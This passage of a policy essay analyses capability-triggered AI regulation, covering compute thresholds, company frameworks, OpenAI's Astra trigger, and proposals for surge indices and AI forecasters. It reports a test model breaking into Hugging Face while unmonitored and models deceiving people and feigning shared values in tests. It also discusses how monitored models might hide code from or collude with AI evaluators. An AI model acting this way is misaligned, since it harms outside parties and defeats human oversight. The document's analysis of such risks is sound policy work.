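Amodei and Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for carrying out the policy, have the final say on Anthropic's risk assessments and a strong commercial interest in faster research. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the October filing as a business plan built on AI that improves AI, and concludes that Anthropic would not slow down by itself. The pretraining delay a month later shows that this conclusion was too strong, although the commercial incentive to speed up research remains.

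Other incentives favour disclosure. Investors can sue a company that leaves a material risk out of its registration statement, which may help explain why Anthropic made its clearest admissions there. Declaring the threshold met also invites scrutiny that Anthropic could have avoided by waiting for firmer evidence, so the determination is hard to explain as self-serving. A company under more pressure could use the same undefined word, "expect", to delay a determination for months.

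Outsiders can't check the forecast behind Anthropic's determination. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative, and that researchers at both organizations were uncertain how to interpret much of it. According to Zinner, the redacted material included forecasts of how future models would score. METR's access ended 12 days before the determination, so its reports don't cover whether those forecasts support it.

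Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to keep other developers from learning how to speed up their research. Brinsa reports that McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His reason for them is serious, because publishing methods that speed up research could leave everyone less time to prepare. But it applies much less to the date by which Anthropic expects a doubling, or to how confident Anthropic is. The filing gave neither and didn't name the models concerned, so nobody will be able to score the forecast later, as forecasters routinely do with public predictions.

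Anthropic has taken some steps that would make its next determination easier to check. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access as its internal risk teams, and Amodei writes that this work has begun. Evaluators who stay inside the company could compare its forecasts with the results as they arrive, which METR could not do in 11 weeks.

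## Trigger rules in AI law and proposals for new ones

Anthropic wrote its own threshold and judged its own forecast, and lawmakers have taken over only part of that judgement. Most AI laws that contain a trigger start from the computing power used to train a model, which officials can measure, but mostly leave developers to decide which capabilities are dangerous and what to do about them.

| Rule | What fires it | Does an expected crossing count? | What follows |
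|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations of training compute | Yes, once the developer knows it will happen | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks, then duties to assess and reduce risk |
| EU code of practice | The company's own risk tiers | The company estimates a date, but no duty depends on it | Stronger safeguards at each tier |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | More than 10^26 operations | Yes, planned compute counts | A published safety framework and incident reports |
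| New York's RAISE Act | Close to California's | Close to California's | The same, with faster incident reports |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Tests and expert judgement | Yes, at the "Critical" level | Safeguards before release, or during development at "Critical" |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Test scores near a dangerous level | Partly, because the alert level allows for growth before the next test | A response plan |

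### Computing power as an early signal

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", its term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models, once training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Article 52*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold or after they learn that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory text, explains that the rule includes expected crossings because developers allocate computing power well before training and so know early how large a model will be.

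The two weeks start when the developer knows a run will cross the threshold, so notice can come before training begins. Suppose a developer trains on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 percent of that speed. The run would pass the threshold of 10^25 operations in about three days and reach 10^26 in about a month. If the two weeks started only at the crossing, the run could use nearly six times the threshold before the Commission heard about it. The actual rule is forecast-triggered, with very little forecast error, since the developer controls the quantity it is predicting.

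Training compute is a poor guide to what a model will be able to do. EU negotiators set their threshold at 10^25 operations in December 2023. If better algorithms have since tripled the value of each operation every year, as in Anthropic's example of ordinary progress, a model trained just under the threshold in December 2026 would match one trained with 27 times as much compute in December 2023. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) reported that the threshold covered every frontier model at the time and might change. A fixed threshold can keep covering the frontier for years while increasingly capable models are trained below it.

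Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, adds that recent gains have come from training after the main run, as well as from the longer computing at answer time that Leicht described. The EU partly addresses this by letting the European Commission designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk because of other features. The Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A developer whose model crosses the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose systemic risk, and officials can accept that argument.

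California's law also uses a compute threshold. It applies to anyone who trains, or starts training, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and it adds duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those larger developers must publish the capability thresholds they use and how they assess them, but the state doesn't set the thresholds. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. Its normal reporting deadline is shorter, at 72 hours.

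Neither state's law requires a developer to stop when a model passes a dangerous-capability test. Incident reports help with the detection lag only after something has gone wrong.

### Dates for the next risk tier

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to requiring forecasts of capability. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, signatories divide each serious risk into tiers and estimate when they expect a model to exceed the highest tier that their models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, along with their assumptions. METR's (2025) template for company frameworks based on the code includes a section for these estimates.

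OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the EU code and California's law, has three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It gives no date for any of them. The document is a public summary, so the dates may be in the full version that regulators can see, in which case nobody else can check them against what happened.

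The code doesn't require developers to act on the dates either. A regulator could fix that without new tests by requiring a developer to start preparing once it estimates a 10 percent chance of reaching the next tier within the time it needs to prepare. Developers would then have a reason to give later dates, so regulators would need to keep the old estimates and publish how accurate they were.

In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each dangerous capability level, at a point where a model might reach that level before the next round of tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025 without reaching the dangerous level, and the company said it had sped up its work on safeguards. This safety margin relies on a short forecast, so it works only if the company has correctly estimated how much capabilities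 will grow between tests.

### OpenAI's trigger in August 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model at the "High" level makes existing dangers significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while it is still developing the model. The requirement for safeguards during development also applies to models that OpenAI forecasts will reach "Critical".

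The leading indicator for OpenAI's "Critical" threshold on AI that improves AI is an AI agent better than any human research scientist. The lagging indicator is progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. If "several" means three, the lagging indicator would be met only after OpenAI had made as much progress as it would in 15 months at the 2024 pace. Anthropic's threshold for the same danger requires only a doubling of the pace, and an expected doubling is enough.

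The cyberattack threshold was the first to be applied. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" level. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

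OpenAI started its safeguards 25 days earlier than if it had waited for confirmation. That is only about a sixth of a doubling at the 4.7-month pace AISI measured for cyber tasks, but the safeguards mattered during those days because the model was already in use inside the company. The trigger relied on a probability about the present, which is easier to estimate than one about next year, but the cost-loss rule applies to both.

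The response was narrower than the framework's wording, under which OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for a "Critical" model. OpenAI instead wrote stricter security rules and let work that met them continue. It added in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that the company planned a broad release but would let only selected testers use the model's full abilities.

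Those pauses also followed an incident in which a different model, while OpenAI was testing it, broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring that model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated what the model could do. If a company turns on a safeguard only for models it expects to be dangerous, the safeguard won't cover a model whose danger the company underestimates.

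OpenAI now monitors every training run and test in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of the computing it covers. The system is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue removes most of the decision lag but leads to more false alarms.

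### Tightening the rules when progress speeds up

Pranav Mehta, a researcher at the MATS programme, has proposed a trigger that many companies would share. It borrows from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators agreed in the Basel III accords that banks should hold extra capital when lending grows unusually fast compared with the economy, and could use it in a slump. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, applies the idea to the models that AI companies use internally:

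1. Officials give each model a score, C × A × R. C is its effective training compute, A is how autonomously it works and R is how many people and systems it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1. A model with 10^27 operations, an A of 0.5 and an R of 0.2 scores 10^26.
2. They add up the scores of the leading developers and measure how fast the total has grown over a recent window. This growth rate is the core of the Capability Surge Index. Benchmark trends and models that pass preset danger levels in tests also feed into it.
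3. When the index rises, a public coordinator decides whether to tighten requirements, for example with more testing, outside audits or limits on how quickly companies deploy models. The coordinator has to explain the decision in public but can depart from the index.
4. When progress slows, the requirements relax.

Mehta would match the window to capability's doubling time, from a few weeks to a few quarters. A short window would detect a change quickly but cause frequent false alarms, as in the earlier three-month example. Those false alarms would impose a fairly small burden because the coordinator could soon lift the extra requirements.

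A total for the whole industry can take much longer to show that one developer has sped up. Suppose five developers have equal scores that double every seven months, and one of them speeds up to doubling every 3.5 months. At first, the total grows only 1.2 times as fast as before. After 14 months, the fast developer accounts for half of the total, which is then growing 1.5 times as fast as before. By then that developer's score has grown 16-fold, compared with fourfold on the old trend. An index for each company would avoid this delay.

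The scoring also does not directly reflect industry-wide increases, because Mehta defines A and R relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems so far. If every company's models became twice as autonomous, A would not change for any of them. The index would not reflect the increase unless it also appeared in the benchmark trends or in effective compute.

For sudden jumps, Mehta adds triggers that tighten controls at once, such as a model crossing a danger threshold in a test. Mehta calls these triggers forward-looking, but they respond to a result that has already been observed, so the design remains trend-triggered and protection still arrives late by the time it takes to prepare.

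The best feature of Mehta's proposal is that it requires stricter safeguards when experts have spent few hours attacking a model. Under most trend-triggered rules, a developer that tests less delays the trigger. Under Mehta's, a company that keeps testers out faces tighter rules. An hour with full access to the model counts in full, while an hour with only the public interface counts for a fifth, although Mehta stresses that these weights are placeholders.

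Companies could still manipulate the scores, as banks did by choosing favourable assumptions for their own risk models. Basel regulators responded with a floor that stops a bank's own calculation from bringing its total below 72.5 percent of the result from a standard formula. Mehta proposes standard tables for A and R, publication of both the company's score and the standard one, and outside audits. But auditors can check a bank's loans against its accounts, and no equivalent check exists for autonomy. Mehta acknowledges this, and also that central banks can limit the damage after a financial failure, while nothing comparable would limit the damage from a misaligned AI system that had spread.

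The banking record is also mixed on whether officials would use the power. The US Federal Reserve has been able to raise this capital buffer since 2016 but left it at zero through 2025. The Bank of England raised its buffer, then cut it to zero in March 2020 so that banks could keep lending through the pandemic. Mehta argues that rules that visibly relax are more likely to survive a change of government. That seems plausible, but the American case suggests a coordinator with full discretion might never tighten them.

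### AI forecasters inside the companies

Jason Abaluck, an economist at Yale, would replace the trailing average with forecasts. His paper *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026) proposes that a government agency or its contractor run several AI models as forecasters, with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each model estimates the probability of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and 12 months if a company continues its current or planned work. If the probability passes a set level, the company pauses frontier development and people audit it. Work resumes once the forecast probability of disaster after resuming has stayed lower for a fixed period.

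The forecast must assume that work continues. Otherwise, it would fall as soon as forecasters expected the pause to prevent the disaster, and the trigger would no longer be met. Abaluck also wants each question to be as precise as a contract on a betting market. In his example, OpenAI releases a future GPT-7 before June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards. The question is whether an AI-assisted biological incident will kill at least a million people by June 2029, with access to the model as a substantial cause.

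#### How good the forecasters are

Abaluck uses results from ForecastBench, which tests AI models and people on questions about future events. ForecastBench scores forecasts by Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. In 2025–26, a model chosen only on its earlier results beat the best 2024 models by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.013). The best models were about as good as the median member of the public but still worse than superforecasters.

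The comparison with people is indirect, because people answered only one set of questions, in July 2024. Abaluck linked the two periods through GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which both answered six rounds in 2025. GPT-4.1 was better by a steady 0.015. Models have improved since he published the proposal in June 2026, so the gap with superforecasters may have narrowed.

A good Brier score on ordinary questions is weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate the risk of rare disasters, though. If the true chance of a disaster is 1 percent, a forecaster who says 0.1 percent is wrong by a factor of ten, but this worsens the score by only (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008, on average. That is less than a hundredth of the gap between GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A regulator choosing forecasters by their scores could easily pick one who underestimates the risk of disaster tenfold.

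Abaluck proposes testing the forecasters on related events that happen more often, such as security incidents, release dates and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. For example, Claude Mythos Preview made the training code for a small neural network run about 52 times as fast, compared with four times for a skilled person, and forecasters could try to predict how much later models will achieve on similar tasks. Their accuracy would show whether they understand the steps towards danger, but estimating how likely those steps are to end in disaster would remain a matter of judgement.

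#### False alarms and concealment

The forecasters could monitor a training run as it happens, so the detection lag might shrink to days. A pause also takes little preparation. The main drawback is false alarms. Abaluck suggests that the overall risk might be the highest of the separate risks. If the regulator tracks four disasters, and each forecast wrongly exceeds the limit in 2 percent of weeks, independently of the others, at least one will do so in about 8 percent of weeks, or about four weeks a year. Requiring a high reading to last several weeks would reduce false alarms but bring back some of the lag.

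Abaluck leaves the pause level for later work but notes that a 10 percent chance of extinction within a year would require immediate action. He also points out that a high forecast shows that something has to change, but not which measure would help.

Abaluck proposes several safeguards against concealment. Developers would not know which AI models were evaluating their models, and the evaluators would come from different sources to make collusion with those models less likely. The evaluators would run in sealed environments and release only probabilities, along with explanations for regulators. Auditors would check that records were complete, and companies that hid information could lose their permission to train models or face criminal charges. Abaluck doubts that anyone can completely stop advanced models from hiding code from the evaluators.

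The few companies that make models strong enough for this work are the ones the regulator would be evaluating. Models trained on similar data may also make similar mistakes, so agreement among them would be weak evidence. The Hugging Face breach shows that access to inside information isn't enough either. OpenAI's staff had all the information that Abaluck would give the forecasters, and they still underestimated the model.

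Political credibility may be the hardest test. A government would have to stop a very valuable company's work because of a probability whose explanation the public couldn't read, and the company would certainly challenge the decision in court. It would be safer to start by having the forecasters trigger an audit instead of a pause, and to record their predictions for a few years. A judge could then examine that record before anyone relied on the forecasters to stop development.

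### Preparing on a forecast and regulating on evidence

Governments can also decide to prepare for a measure separately from deciding to use it. The 1976 vaccine planners could have done this by making the vaccine and waiting for a second outbreak before using it. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, recommend that governments build the ability to regulate now and avoid heavy rules until evidence shows they are needed. Under their proposal, governments would require reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, prepare to test models before release and share information with allies. They would also write definitions that regulators can update without a new law, and publish voluntary standards for protecting model weights.

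Winter and Bullock's argument assumes only that governments take a long time to build expertise and that there is a real possibility AI will transform society within about ten years. As with if-then commitments, people who disagree about when AI might transform society can support the same preparations.

In the worked example, the total lag is ten months, and each month of late protection costs nine times as much as a month of early protection, which costs c. If better access for testers cuts the detection lag from four months to two, and early work cuts the preparation time from six months to one, the remaining three months of lateness cost 27c. The early work costs 3.6c if it begins three years before the crossing and costs a tenth as much per month as full protection. The table compares this approach with the other rules when the forecast's standard error, σ, is six months or two years.

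| Rule | Cost if σ is 6 months | Cost if σ is 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Trend-triggered, ten-month lag | 90c | 90c |
| Forecast-triggered | 10.5c | 42c |
| Staged, if developers also prepare | 31c | 31c |
| Staged, if only the government prepares | 76c | 76c |

A staged rule beats a forecast-triggered one when the forecast is very uncertain, but only if developers prepare too. Winter and Bullock keep the security standards voluntary and expect the burden on companies to be negligible. If developers do little, government preparation saves two of the ten months. It saves much more time where passing a law would otherwise cause most of the delay. A regulator that already has the power to act might need three months instead of the 24 that Transformer warned of, and capability would grow 1.5-fold in that time instead of 28-fold.

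Companies have little to game while the costly second step isn't tied to any particular score. But Winter and Bullock don't say what evidence would be enough to trigger that step, which makes the same long arguments that have delayed other decisions likely. Xavier proposes that public institutions write if-then triggers that automatically tighten access to the AI they use or suspend it, and review those triggers every three or six months. Nobody has tested that framework, but a staged law could use the same approach for its second step.

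Winter and Bullock also argue that the stakes are so high that almost anything a government can do to improve the outcome slightly is worth its cost. That reasoning can justify almost any precaution, so low cost is a better argument for their measures.

Even a low-cost reporting system carries a risk. Mehta warns that a later government could use it to spy on companies or punish those out of favour. Mehta suggests remedies that would also suit a staged rule, including legal limits on how officials use the data and an expiry date unless lawmakers renew the system. However, the system could then expire just before it was needed.

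### Whether governments and companies will act on a trigger

Good forecasts have had little effect on AI policy so far. In *Powerless Predictions*, written a month after *AI 2027* came out, Leicht blames a missing link between forecasters and the people who lobby for laws. He argues that advocates in 2023 did not foresee that commercial interest would turn governments against safety measures, or that ties to one party would make those measures easy to repeal. They also didn't anticipate how quickly compute thresholds would become imprecise, which he thinks contributed to the veto of SB 1047.

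Many policy professionals argue that an hour of reacting to events is worth more than ten hours of preparation. Leicht thinks AI is an exception because proposals can become outdated while people are writing them and chances to pass laws are brief. He wants each organisation to bet on one specific prediction, such as job losses coming before catastrophic misuse, and to build its alliances around it. An organisation that bets wrongly may become irrelevant, but he expects the field as a whole to cover the possibilities.

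That is sensible advice for a campaign group, but a government can't rely entirely on one prediction. One advantage of a forecast-triggered law is that lawmakers can pass it while they are paying attention to AI, and it can take effect after they have moved on. However, it could be repealed before then. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI lasted about 15 months before his successor revoked it.

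Some critics think the if-then approach was a mistake because it lets governments and companies agree to act later. They say safety advocates spent years on tests and company policies when they should have pressed for immediate measures such as legal liability or limits on computing power. They note that no government has built a capability test into a law that restricts development. They also argue that direct rules have attracted more support, and cite SB 1047's liability provisions and the EU's AI Act, which imposes duties without waiting for a dangerous capability.

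Defenders reply that almost no politicians were ready to slow AI down in 2023, and that a pause then would have sacrificed years of useful safety research while removing little risk, because the models weren't yet very dangerous. Work on tests also began before the commitments and has other uses. There is no way to test which side is right about 2023. The critics are largely right about the law, since most legal triggers in force depend on compute and lead to paperwork. They are less right about companies, since OpenAI did hold back its work on Astra when its trigger fired, although it chose how much to hold back.

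A related criticism is that developers have already passed the warning signs people would have chosen a few years ago. Someone writing a commitment in 2020 might have promised to pause if an AI system deceived people or pretended to share their values. Models have since done both in tests, and development has continued. On this view, companies should act as if they had made those promises and pause until safety researchers agree on what protections are needed.

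Companies never made those promises, and tripwires are easy to choose in hindsight, once we know which ones models have crossed. A cautious person in 2020 might also have chosen signs that turned out to be harmless. But the criticism does identify a real weakness, which is that companies can rewrite today's commitments. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, remain more protective than that competitor and judge that overall risk won't meaningfully increase.

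To separate justified changes from convenient ones, lawmakers could require a company to publish any loosening of its framework before it tests the next model, along with what the old wording would have required. Updates can also come late. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached "Critical". It announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026, eleven days after saying it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached that level.
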